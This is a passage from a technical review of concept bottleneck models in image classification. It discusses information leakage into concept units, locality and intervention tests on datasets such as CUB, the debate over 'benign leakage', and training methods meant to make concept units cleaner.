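The predictor checks the rules in order and uses the first one that applies. If none applies, it predicts that the component is absent. With ten rules that each apply to 30% of inputs and are right 98% of the time, the bound is $0.02+0.7^{10}$, or about 5%.

The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the rules applied independently, but the theorem doesn't state independence as a condition. If the ten rules are based on ten components that are copies of each other, they amount to a single rule, so 70% of inputs remain uncovered and the bound can fail. But the main point doesn't depend on the bound. If other components together predict component $j$ well, a unit can achieve a low loss while ignoring its own region.

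This problem is most severe with class-level labels. On CUB, these labels let a network predict every attribute from the species, so the loss doesn't favour the wing over the head as evidence of wing colour. When a photograph hides the wing, only cues to the species can predict the label, so the loss favours evidence from outside the wing. If a label-only network resembles a reference trained this way, it may be only because both networks recognise species.

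Saralajew and colleagues tested the effect of the labels directly. They used BagNet-33, a network whose features each depend on one patch of 33 × 33 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Each component's score comes from the patch that matches it best, so the researchers could see where the evidence was without a saliency method. They trained the model once on the voted species labels and once on the original annotations of each photograph, in both cases without the species itself. The table shows how often the best patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part:

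| Body part | Voted species labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

These figures cover only attributes that were present, visible and correctly predicted by the model. With voted labels, even the units for attributes of other parts mostly used the head, which is a good guide to the species. The two models differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused much of this. Labels for each photograph helped but didn't solve the problem. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the best patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same kind of attribute. It was closer 52% of the time with voted labels and 57% with labels for each photograph, where chance is 50%.

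Limiting units to small patches also lowers their accuracy. With ResNet-50, whose features can depend on most of the image, the same design predicted 95.8% of the voted labels correctly. It predicted 90.4% correctly with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches. A linear probe on the component scores identified the species 72% of the time with ResNet-50, 43% with 33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Some of the decline occurs because small patches miss large shapes and patterns. The rest probably comes from losing cues to the species.

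Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part for each attribute that was present. In the BagNet model with voted labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their attributes by only 0.135. In a concept embedding model, blurring the part an attribute describes lowered its score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model used the blurred areas even though its attribute scores hardly depended on them.

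### Locality with pretrained backbones

Many recent CBMs start from a large pretrained network, and some don't use human component labels. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such label-free models by blacking out the region of each component that was present. On CUB, the original label-free CBM kept 87% of its component score on average, and VLG-CBM, which uses boxes from an object detector during training, kept 90%. Their own model, which compares image patches with text descriptions in CLIP and trains each unit to rely on the patches that match, kept 79%.

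These percentages slightly overstate the problem because the scores are probabilities, and a score of 0.5 would mean no evidence either way. In the original label-free CBM, the scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. But most of the evidence remained after the deletion, even in the model designed for locality.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, give the broadest test of models trained on component labels. They tested twelve earlier CBMs and their own, EA-CBM, on the same backbone, CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision transformer, which dates from 2021 but is still common in this literature. For each component present, they made a saliency map, centred a window of 90 × 90 pixels on its peak, and counted a hit if the window touched the right region. This is a generous criterion, because the window covers 16% of the image. Sequential CBMs scored between 52% on PACO-LVIS, a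 dataset of parts of everyday objects, and 88% on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. On CUB they scored 56%, even though Yan and colleagues used labels for each photograph. With CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, they scored 38% on CUB.

EA-CBM adds training terms that use outlines of the correct regions. Some of these terms move the saliency map onto the region. Another term rewards the network if disrupting the region lowers the unit's output more than disrupting other parts of the same object. Yan and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which they replaced the region with a plain colour and checked whether the output fell more than it did when they removed an area of similar size elsewhere on the object. If the region didn't matter, this would happen about half the time. The table gives map hits and then removal results, from one training run each:

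| Training | CUB | PACO-LVIS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component and class labels only | 18%, 66% | 40%, 57% | 33%, 93% |
| With the map terms | 98%, 67% | 83%, 61% | 100%, 94% |
| With the map and disruption terms | 98%, 96% | 84%, 78% | 100%, 96% |

The map terms raised the hit rate on CUB from 18% to 98% but hardly changed the effect of removing the region. This is possible because the patches in a vision transformer exchange information, so the features at the wing's position can also describe the head. The maps had the opposite error on FunnyBirds. Without any region terms, two-thirds of them missed the right region, yet removing that region had the larger effect 93% of the time. Margeloiu and colleagues were right to doubt saliency maps, since they can show a locality problem that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

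Component accuracy was almost the same in all three rows, so it can't reveal the difference either. The removal test is more informative, and shows that the failure persists with pretrained backbones but varies greatly between datasets. Concept embedding models scored 51% on PACO-LVIS (close to chance), 68% on CUB and 83% on FunnyBirds. FunnyBirds also has the most favourable labels of the three. They come from the settings that generated each image, and the training set includes birds with parts removed and labelled as absent, so a unit can't always predict whether a part is present from the rest of the bird.

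## Correcting concept units by hand, and the dispute over harmful leakage

The removal tests change the image and check a concept unit's output. An experimenter can also change the unit's output and check the label prediction, which shows what the label predictor uses the unit for. This procedure is called intervention, and its results have become the main evidence in a dispute about leakage. Some researchers want to eliminate leakage because it can cause corrections to make the label prediction worse. Others argue that some leakage is harmless and that practical models need it.

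### The intervention test

The experimenter runs the network on test images and records its label accuracy, then replaces one predicted component with its true value and recomputes the label prediction. Repeating this until every component has its true value gives a curve of label accuracy against the number of corrections.

On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the findings in a fixed order chosen with validation data. Correcting two findings reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, they corrected attributes in groups, because a person who sees a wing's colour can answer every yes/no question about it at once. They skipped parts that the photograph didn't show. The concept units in the sequential and joint bird models output logits, which have no true value to copy in, so Koh and colleagues set each unit to the 95th percentile of its training outputs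 if the attribute was present and the 5th if it was absent.

Corrections can also lower accuracy. In the two-component example, the leaky unit for $c_1$ outputs 0.1 when both components are false, 0.3 when only $c_2$ is true, and 0.9 otherwise. A label predictor can ignore the other unit and answer "true" whenever this output exceeds 0.2, which is always right. Replacing the output with the true value of $c_1$ changes 0.3 to 0 when only $c_2$ is true. The prediction for that case becomes wrong, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The rounded output was already correct, so the correction only erased the extra information that the predictor relied on. Koh and colleagues saw this effect in a joint X-ray model with a low weight on the component loss ($\lambda=0.01$), where correcting the findings slightly increased the error.

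With a different label predictor, the corrections don't reveal the same leakage. If the predictor adds the two units' outputs and returns "true" when the sum exceeds 0.5, its predictions are correct before, during and after the corrections. If the units sometimes made mistakes, corrections would even raise its accuracy. A network can therefore have leakage even if correcting its units maintains or improves its accuracy.

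A dip partway along the curve does not prove leakage, although Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response as certain proof of it. Suppose the label is true if exactly one of two components is true, and the hard units for those components are both wrong on the same random 10% of images. The two mistakes cancel out, so the label prediction is always right. Correcting only the first unit makes the prediction wrong on those 10%, and correcting the second makes it right again. Yet neither unit contains any information about the label or the other component beyond what the true value of its own component provides.

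Accuracy at the end of the curve depends only on the label predictor, because by then corrections have replaced all of a plain CBM's original concept outputs. A predictor trained on true components, as in independent training, will do well there whatever the units contain. Koh and colleagues found that independent models responded best to correction, but this is expected from their training and is little evidence that their units are cleaner. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray models' label predictor with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, for reasons they couldn't explain. This happened even in the independent model, whose component predictions were unchanged.

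The steepness of the curve is no better a measure of cleanliness. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard CBMs started well below the paper's own models and improved slowly with the first few corrections, but eventually reached high accuracy. To test a network trained only on components, an experimenter would first have to fit a label predictor to its outputs and then correct those outputs. A fall in accuracy at the end of the resulting curve would be good evidence that the outputs contain extra information about the label.

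### Models that leak by design

Two designs deliberately let extra information through to keep label accuracy from falling when the component set is incomplete. A hybrid CBM adds unlabelled units, sometimes hundreds, alongside the concept units, similar to the spare unit in the missing-component experiment. The label predictor receives both kinds of unit, but a correction changes only the concept units.

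The concept embedding model comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each component, the network computes two vectors from the image: $\hat c_i^{+}$ for the case where the component is true and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for the case where it is false. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability $\hat p_i$, and the label predictor receives the mixture

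$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}$$

A correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0. If the network gave a probability of 0.1 to a component that is true, the correction replaces a mixture that is nine-tenths $\hat c_i^{-}$ with pure $\hat c_i^{+}$. Both vectors depend on the image, so any information $\hat c_i^{+}$ contains about the species or the other components remains after the correction. In a plain CBM, by contrast, the correction overwrites everything the unit contained.

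Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also randomly corrected each component a quarter of the time during training, so that the label predictor would learn to use corrections. They found that later corrections improved concept embedding models on CUB and a face dataset much more with this method, which they call RandInt, than without it. Large hybrid CBMs were accurate, but corrections barely helped them. Deliberately wrong values didn't hurt them much either, so their label predictors must have relied mainly on the unlabelled units.

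One of their experiments shows how much the vectors contain. They trained a concept embedding model on only 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then fitted a linear classifier to its vectors to predict the other 84. It got 94.3% of them right, compared with 91.8% for the same classifier on a hybrid CBM. They count this in the model's favour, since it makes the vectors useful for other tasks. But in a reference network it would be a fault, because a vector for wing colour shouldn't contain information about the beak beyond what wing colour itself reveals. (Some of the 94.3% is legitimate, because bird attributes correlate.)

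Leakage can even make a network respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues use the term alignment leakage for an effect of random corrections during training, which reward the network for putting more label information into the vector that a correction would select. Suppose a component is true and $\hat p_i$ is 0.7. If $\hat c_i^{+}$ contains the label and $\hat c_i^{-}$ contains noise, a correction removes the noise from the mixture and makes the label easier to predict, whatever the component means. They measured how much more label information the matching vectors contained than the non-matching ones. They found a clear excess on CUB and on their three-component data but none on dSprites, Shapes3D or the skin-lesion images, so alignment leakage can't explain in general why the models respond well to corrections.

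Extra information that survives corrections also causes problems when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added random noise to bird photographs and corrected all the components. A plain CBM then reached the same accuracy on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because its corrected bottleneck no longer depends on the image. A concept embedding model did significantly worse on the noisy photographs, because its corrected vectors still differed between clean and noisy photographs and the label predictor had not been trained on vectors like the noisy ones. They call this effect leakage poisoning. Changing the image after correcting every component also provides a test that the ordinary intervention curve does not. If the label prediction still changes with the image, the bottleneck contains something besides the components.

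### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote both papers, argued in June 2026 that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Annotators rarely label everything that a task depends on. If the input contains information about the task label that the annotated components lack, a model with perfectly clean units has to be less accurate than an ordinary network, and can only close the gap by letting that information through.

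He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each component's representation must consist of a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it doesn't. Write $R$ for all the remainders together, $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label, and $C_{-i}$ for all the true components except the $i$th. The conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

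$$\text{localization:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the label information in the input that is missing from the components. Localization means that the correctable part adds as much label information to the rest of the bottleneck as the true component adds to the other true components. If the remainder already contained wing colour, correcting the wing-colour unit would add no label information, and localization would fail.

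To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the label loss after every component has been given its true value. If the corrected bottleneck contains exactly $C$ and $R$, and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The network can't change $H(Y\mid C)$, so reducing this loss means increasing the information in the remainders. Independent training is the limiting case in which this term outweighs everything else. The objective doesn't directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it emerges anyway because training favours simple solutions and using a corrected unit is simpler than encoding the same component again elsewhere.

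His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. He trained a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units and the added loss, and compared it with an independently trained CBM, which he treats as clean. Both label predictors are linear, so he could also compare their weights. For each species, he took the five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same attributes:

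| Model | Species right | Component AUC | Top-five weights shared with an independent CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.6% | 0.939 | 4.45 (another seed) |
| Hybrid CBM with the added loss | 73.3% | 0.937 | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without the added loss | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid model was 26 points more accurate, had almost the same component AUC, and responded well to corrections. Its five largest weights for each species nearly always fell on the same attributes as the clean model's, although they could have fallen on any of 522 units. He concludes that the two models use the attributes in much the same way, and that anyone who calls the clean model interpretable should say the same of the leaky one.

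The weight comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second. It covers only five of the 522 inputs, and many small weights can together affect a score more than a few large ones. For inputs between 0 and 1, five weights of 1 can change a species' score by at most 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 can change it by 25. Something outside the true attributes must account for most of the 26 points, but a list of the largest weights doesn't show what it is.

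He also applied the added loss to a network trained with no component loss. He picked 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and overwrote them with the true attribute values when computing the added loss. After training, the network responded to corrections, and the neurons' own outputs predicted their assigned attributes with an average AUC of 0.808. This is evidence for his hypothesis that localization can emerge without a dedicated loss, but not about label-only networks, because the true attribute values entered training through the overwritten neurons.

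The approach did not work on every dataset. With all 112 bird attributes, every leaky model he tested responded to corrections, though some only weakly. On a set of animal photographs, with only 9 of the 85 attributes, the added loss made joint CBMs with ordinary probability units more accurate than independent ones before any corrections. But the joint models' accuracy fell as he corrected them, because they had no remainder and each correction overwrote the leaked information.

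### Objections about interpretation and safety

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of what can go wrong. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and tumour grade is one of its components. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the components, so the network may learn to encode signs of spread in the unit for tumour grade. A doctor who inspects the components can't see this. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

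Espinosa Zarlenga's definition excludes the second problem, because signs of spread would have to be in a part that the correction doesn't change. He accepts that the first problem remains, but argues that when the components are incomplete, no model's predictions can be fully explained in terms of them, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. But the doctor can at least trace the clean model's mistakes to components she can see, while the leaky model may be right or wrong because of something no one has named.

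He also objects that critics rarely define interpretability in a way an experiment could test. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it doesn't apply to leakage poisoning, which concerns label accuracy on altered images. He acknowledges leakage poisoning and the related risk that leaked information includes misleading cues, such as an image's background. He regards reliance on such cues as a general weakness of neural networks and doesn't try to rebut the concern.

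### Harm from partial corrections

Even benign leakage can make corrections harmful. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of components $S$ as the resulting change in average label loss,

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing$$

where $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss before any correction. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the coauthors.

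They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their example, a labelled component $C$ and an unlabelled component $U$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the task is to predict $Y=C+bU$. The concept unit's output $\hat C$ is wrong with probability $p$. Instead of $U$, the remainder contains $Z=\hat C\oplus U$, which is 1 if exactly one of $\hat C$ and $U$ is 1. The label predictor always recovers $U$ by comparing $Z$ with $\hat C$, even when $\hat C$ is wrong.

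Correcting a wrong $\hat C$ breaks the comparison. $Z$ still reflects the old value, so the predictor now gets $U$ wrong, and the prediction error grows from 1 to $b$. With $p=0.01$ and $b=10$, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. This shortfall approaches zero as $p$ does, but increasing $b$ can keep the harm arbitrarily large.

The proof doesn't refute all of the earlier argument. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't guarantee a good response, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The added loss would also discourage this solution, since a network that stored $U$ directly in the remainder would have no loss after the correction. But that loss only covers the case in which someone corrects every component, and a doctor with a hundred findings to check will correct only a few.

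Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB, using the original annotations of each photograph. They drew 80 sets of 50 attributes and trained hybrid CBMs on each set, with 32 unlabelled units on top of frozen CLIP features. They then corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 attributes raised the label loss by 0.020 on average in models trained without the added loss, and lowered it by 0.002 in models trained with it. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss still rose above its uncorrected value at some point.

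That figure overstates the harm, because the researchers counted any increase in loss above $10^{-8}$. The largest increase in each model averaged 0.0054, compared with a loss of 5.3 for guessing at random among 200 species. These increases are averaged over all test photographs, though, so the harm may be larger on some of them. Adding a further training term that penalises increases from one correction to the next reduced the largest increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Harm tended to be greater when the chosen attributes left more of the label unexplained.

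The added loss also raised the mean squared error of the component predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, a drawback that the earlier experiment didn't show. The further term reduced the error only to 0.146. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

### Benign leakage in a reference network

All of these definitions of harm concern a person who uses the label prediction. The argument for leakage also depends on that use, because leakage's main benefit is higher label accuracy. A reference network needs clean units but doesn't have to predict the label well, or at all, so the independent CBM with 47.6% label accuracy is a better choice than the hybrid one with 73.3%.

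The extra information in the hybrid model is also the kind most likely to mislead a comparison with a label-only network. The 22 attributes aren't enough to identify most species, so an accurate label-only network must contain much of the same extra information. If an experimenter found the two bottlenecks similar, the similarity could come entirely from that shared information.

A remainder unit can give a layer a high CKA with the reference even when the layer contains nothing about $c_1$. For example, if the reference has one clean unit for $c_1$ and one remainder unit for an independent missing component $u$, on the same scale, its CKA with a layer that contains only $u$ is 0.71. If the remainder unit has twice the scale of the concept unit, the CKA is 0.97. The same layer's CKA with the concept unit alone is zero.

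An experimenter using a hybrid CBM should therefore leave out the unlabelled units. Even then, the comparison may not be clean, because benign leakage allows the concept units to carry any amount of extra information that the remainder also contains. Suppose the label records both $c_1$ and $u$, the remainder is exactly $u$, and the concept unit outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1 depending on the values of both. Sufficiency holds exactly because the remainder supplies everything $c_1$ lacks, and localization holds exactly because, once $u$ is known, the concept unit adds one bit, the same as $c_1$ would. But a probe on the concept unit alone can still recover $u$ perfectly.

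Concept embedding models don't allow even this partial fix, because each vector mixes the component with any other information the network stores there, leaving no separate units to omit. Correcting all the components first doesn't help, since the selected vectors keep their extra information. In a plain CBM, the same step removes the leakage, but only by replacing the network's outputs with the component labels.

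## Training methods meant to make concept units cleaner

Leaving the label out of training removes most causes of leakage, but a concept unit with a continuous output can still carry information that its component lacks. Researchers have tried to remove this extra information by rounding the output, averaging it, penalising the extra information, or modelling how components depend on each other. For a reference network, the easiest good option is to train the component predictor without the label and round its outputs. If the experimenter needs unrounded activations, a penalty from Almudévar and colleagues is the best supported option, although it works much better on synthetic images than on photographs.

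### Hard concepts need independent training

The simplest way to get a hard CBM's yes/no values is to round each predicted probability. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez instead drew the values at random, so a component with a predicted probability of 0.3 had a 30% chance of being true in each draw. They predicted the label from each of 200 draws and averaged the predictions.

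The average still depends on the probabilities, so extra information can get through. For example, the leaky unit for $c_1$ outputs 0.1 when both components are false, 0.3 when only $c_2$ is true and 0.9 otherwise. Suppose the label predictor gives the label a probability of 1 when the drawn value is true and 0.4 when it is false. The averages are then 0.46, 0.58 and 0.94, and a threshold of 0.5 gets every label right. Independent training prevents this. A predictor trained only on ground-truth values of $c_1$ learns 0.5 for "false", so its averages are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95. It always answers "true" and is right 75% of the time, which is the best accuracy possible from $c_1$ alone. The hard CBM in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* trains jointly on such an average, so its design allows this leak, although the shuffled-label test showed no sign that the model used it.

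Havasi and colleagues trained both parts of their hard models independently. They counted a component prediction as correct only if all 112 bird attributes were right at once:

| Model | Training epochs | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 60 | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 60 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 150 | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 200 | 81.4% | 81.7% |

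They attribute the soft models' lower component accuracy to leakage. But leakage can't explain the independent soft model's lower accuracy, because its component predictor has the same training objective as the hard model's. The hard model trained for two and a half times as many epochs (passes through the training data). On hospital records, where both models trained for 20 epochs, both got all components right 38.7% of the time. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a fairer comparison on the birds, with 100 epochs for each model. The independent soft and hard models both predicted 95.6% of attributes correctly, and they named 63.9% and 64.4% of species correctly, respectively. Rounding therefore loses little accuracy compared with a soft model that also trained independently. The joint soft model named 70.8% of species correctly, but some of that advantage may come from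 leakage.

### Autoregressive prediction and side channels

The autoregressive model in the table predicts components one after another, and each prediction takes the earlier ones as input:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k} p(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

Suppose a photograph shows that an animal has either fur or scales, but not which. A predictor that treats the two separately gives each a probability of 0.5, so a quarter of its draws have both and a quarter have neither. The autoregressive predictor draws a value for fur, then draws a value for scales that is consistent with it. Its label accuracy on the birds was still 76.1% in the 100-epoch comparison, so longer training doesn't explain all of its advantage. Each training epoch takes about 1.6 times as long as the hard model's on the birds and 6.4 times as long on the hospital records.

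Predicting attributes in sequence can make a network more accurate without making it a better reference. The unit for the fiftieth attribute receives the first 49 predictions, so it can be correct while using little of the image. Its output before sampling may then contain information about other components as well as its own.

Havasi and colleagues also wanted hard models to work with incomplete concept sets, so they added a side channel of unlabelled yes/no units, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. During training, the label predictor receives the true components and the side channel's values, so the label loss does not directly train the concept outputs to carry extra information. Another small network learns to predict the side channel from the components alone, so a user can make predictions without the information the side channel takes from the input.

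Comparing predictions with and without that information gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

In the two-component example with only $c_1$ annotated, $C$ is $0.311/0.811=0.38$. On both real datasets, the model with its side channel was about as accurate as a leaky joint model trained on the same partial set. Without the side channel, its accuracy fell to that of a hard model trained without one. This supports Havasi and colleagues' view that the side channel holds the information a joint model would otherwise leak. Leaving the side channel's units out of a reference doesn't fully remove the label's influence, because the label loss still affects any layers that predict both those units and the components.

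### Averaging over dropout samples

Rounding discards the network's uncertainty. To keep it, Lockhart and colleagues averaged many rounded predictions, each made with different neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). If the rounded prediction is "yes" in 70 of 100 runs, the output is 0.7.

The order of rounding and averaging matters. The table shows label accuracy for a nearest-neighbour classifier that received the results:

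| Dataset | Rounded once | Rounded, then averaged | Averaged without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Components always false | 47.4% | 48.7% | 97.9% |
| Component slightly ambiguous for one class | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits without the two component digits | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% |

Averaging the unrounded outputs hardly reduces leakage, because the average still reflects each input's distance from the boundary. Rounding each output before averaging removes that information for inputs far from the boundary, because every run gives the same answer. For inputs nearer the boundary, the share of "yes" answers can still vary with distance.

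Lockhart and colleagues count the gain in the third row as legitimate use of uncertainty. The requirement for a reference network is stricter, because a wing-colour unit that also indicates how hard the wing was to see encodes more than colour. The method also needs many runs per input, and the evidence comes from small networks with one hidden layer of 128 units.

### Penalties on extra information

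Almudévar and colleagues change the training objective instead of the output format. Their penalty asks how well the true component predicts the unit's output. For a yes/no component, it sets a target $m_j$ of 3 if the component is true and −3 if it is false. Up to a constant factor, the added loss for a unit with output $z_j$ is

$$\gamma\,(z_j-m_j)^2$$

A larger $\gamma$ pushes all inputs with the same component value towards the same output. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, which makes any remaining differences harder to detect. The leaky unit from earlier had logits of 2.2 and 1.4 for two inputs that differ only in $c_2$. With this noise, the best threshold would separate them correctly only 66% of the time. A probe that read the outputs before the noise was added could still separate them perfectly, so an experimenter should check the noiseless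 values too.

Their figures given earlier were for withheld factors that are irrelevant to the label. The table uses the same measure, the share of uncertainty that the bottleneck removes, for withheld factors that help to predict the label:

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
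| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3% | 21.8% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The strong penalty worked completely on the two synthetic datasets but barely worked on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that varied images need a more capable network. Prediction errors probably matter too, since about 15% of the component predictions on CIFAR-10 were wrong. If those errors depend on the image, they carry information about it that the true components don't. On CUB and AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the figures are small for every model, which suggests that the true attributes already contain most of the information about the withheld ones.

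Under the strong penalty, component accuracy fell by at most half a point. Label accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB and from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D, where the components carry little information about the label. A reference network doesn't need that lost accuracy. The autoregressive model's label accuracy on MPI3D was about as low, at 24.2%, yet its units held as much extra information as an ordinary CBM's. Its yes/no step comes after the measured representation, so it stops the extra information from reaching the label predictor but doesn't remove it from the units.

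Researchers can't measure information about factors that nobody has recorded, so Almudévar and colleagues looked for substitute measures that need only the component labels. Across models, CKA between the bottleneck and the labels tracked the extra information well, with absolute rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. The oracle impurity score (OIS) did nearly as well, and the disentanglement score was less reliable.

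*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a broader penalty. If the input determines the component, the information between a unit and the input splits into two parts:

$$I(Z_j;X)=I(Z_j;C_j)+I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$$

The unit should keep the first part and lose the second. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second. In the newer method, Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information between the image and the concept layer, and rely on the component loss to preserve the part that belongs there. They have two versions, one based on entropies and one that estimates the mutual information directly. The table gives results on CUB for the direct estimate, with OIS as a percentage:

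| Model | OIS without penalty | OIS with penalty | Species right without | Species right with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.7 | 2.0 | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Hard, joint | 4.3 | 2.6 | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Hard, independent | 3.8 | 3.7 | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Autoregressive | 3.9 | 2.7 | 76.1% | 77.4% |

The penalty did not reduce label accuracy here, and attribute accuracy changed by less than a point. But it did not clearly change the score of the independent hard model, the one closest to what a reference needs. Scores at this level are also hard to interpret, since the hand-made pure units described earlier had an OIS of 4.7. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the attributes, the soft joint model scored 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it, so most of the impurity remained.

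### Modelling how components depend on each other

Some newer models try to predict components more accurately by using the fact that they occur together. The stochastic CBM gives the logits a joint normal distribution. The latent class CBM, which Park introduced in November 2026, sorts images into $K$ unlabelled types with similar combinations of components:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}$$

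Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that the image belongs to type $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of component $j$ within that type. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and black wings and a black crown each have probability 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black crown is 0.5. If someone confirms that the wings are black, the probability of the first type rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black crown rises to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

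This makes corrections far more useful. On CUB, five corrections raised label accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a hard CBM. Without corrections, attribute accuracy was 96.1%, about one percentage point higher than the hard CBM's. With 100 components, the concept layer needs 29,300 parameters, slightly more than the hard CBM's 25,700 and far fewer than the stochastic CBM's 1.3 million.

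Besides shuffling the component labels, Park checked for leakage by replacing all predicted components with true ones. Label accuracy rose, but this is weak evidence that the units are clean, because the label predictor was trained partly on true components.

The main strength of these models suits prediction but is a drawback in a reference network, which is meant to be a standard of separate encoding. One of Park's latent types groups uniformly black birds from several families, including a crow and a grackle. The crown unit's probability depends partly on how well the whole bird fits such a type, so black wings can raise that probability even if the crown isn't visible.

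### The disagreement over hard concepts

Parisini and colleagues write that hard CBMs have no leakage "by definition", since they learn their components without the label and pass on only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their random-plane experiment, they also tested how well yes/no values alone predicted whether a digit was even:

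| Random components | Accuracy from yes/no values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 72.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% |
| 50 | 78.2% |
| 100 | 78.3% |

Chance is 50%, so even meaningless hard components capture much of the data's structure. The researchers conclude that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the components take.

Parisini and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues use "leakage" in different senses. Parisini and colleagues compare each unit with the true value of its own component. By that standard, a unit has no excess information if it correctly indicates which side of a random plane an image falls on. Mahinpei and colleagues consider what the whole set of units reveals about the data, even if the true component values reveal it too. Eight yes/no values have 256 possible combinations, so they could give each of 200 bird species its own combination even if every unit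 held only the true value of its component. Rounding can't prevent this, because the information is in the components themselves.

Parisini and colleagues' claim is also too strong by their own definition of leakage, because a hard unit's mistakes can carry information about the label. Suppose a hard unit for $c_1$ is always right except when only $c_2$ is true, when it wrongly outputs "true" 40% of the time. It is 90% accurate overall. Its output carries 0.43 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.31 for the true value of $c_1$, which gives a concepts-task leakage score of 0.15. Independent training does not reward this pattern of mistakes, and the measured scores for hard CBMs were close to zero. But ambiguous images could still produce it, so an experimenter should measure leakage in a hard reference instead of assuming there is none.

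Which sense matters depends on the comparison. If the experimenter checks one unit at a time, the concern is excess information in each unit. A similarity score for the whole layer also reflects information the components carry together, and even a set of meaningless components could produce some similarity.

### The layers below the concept units

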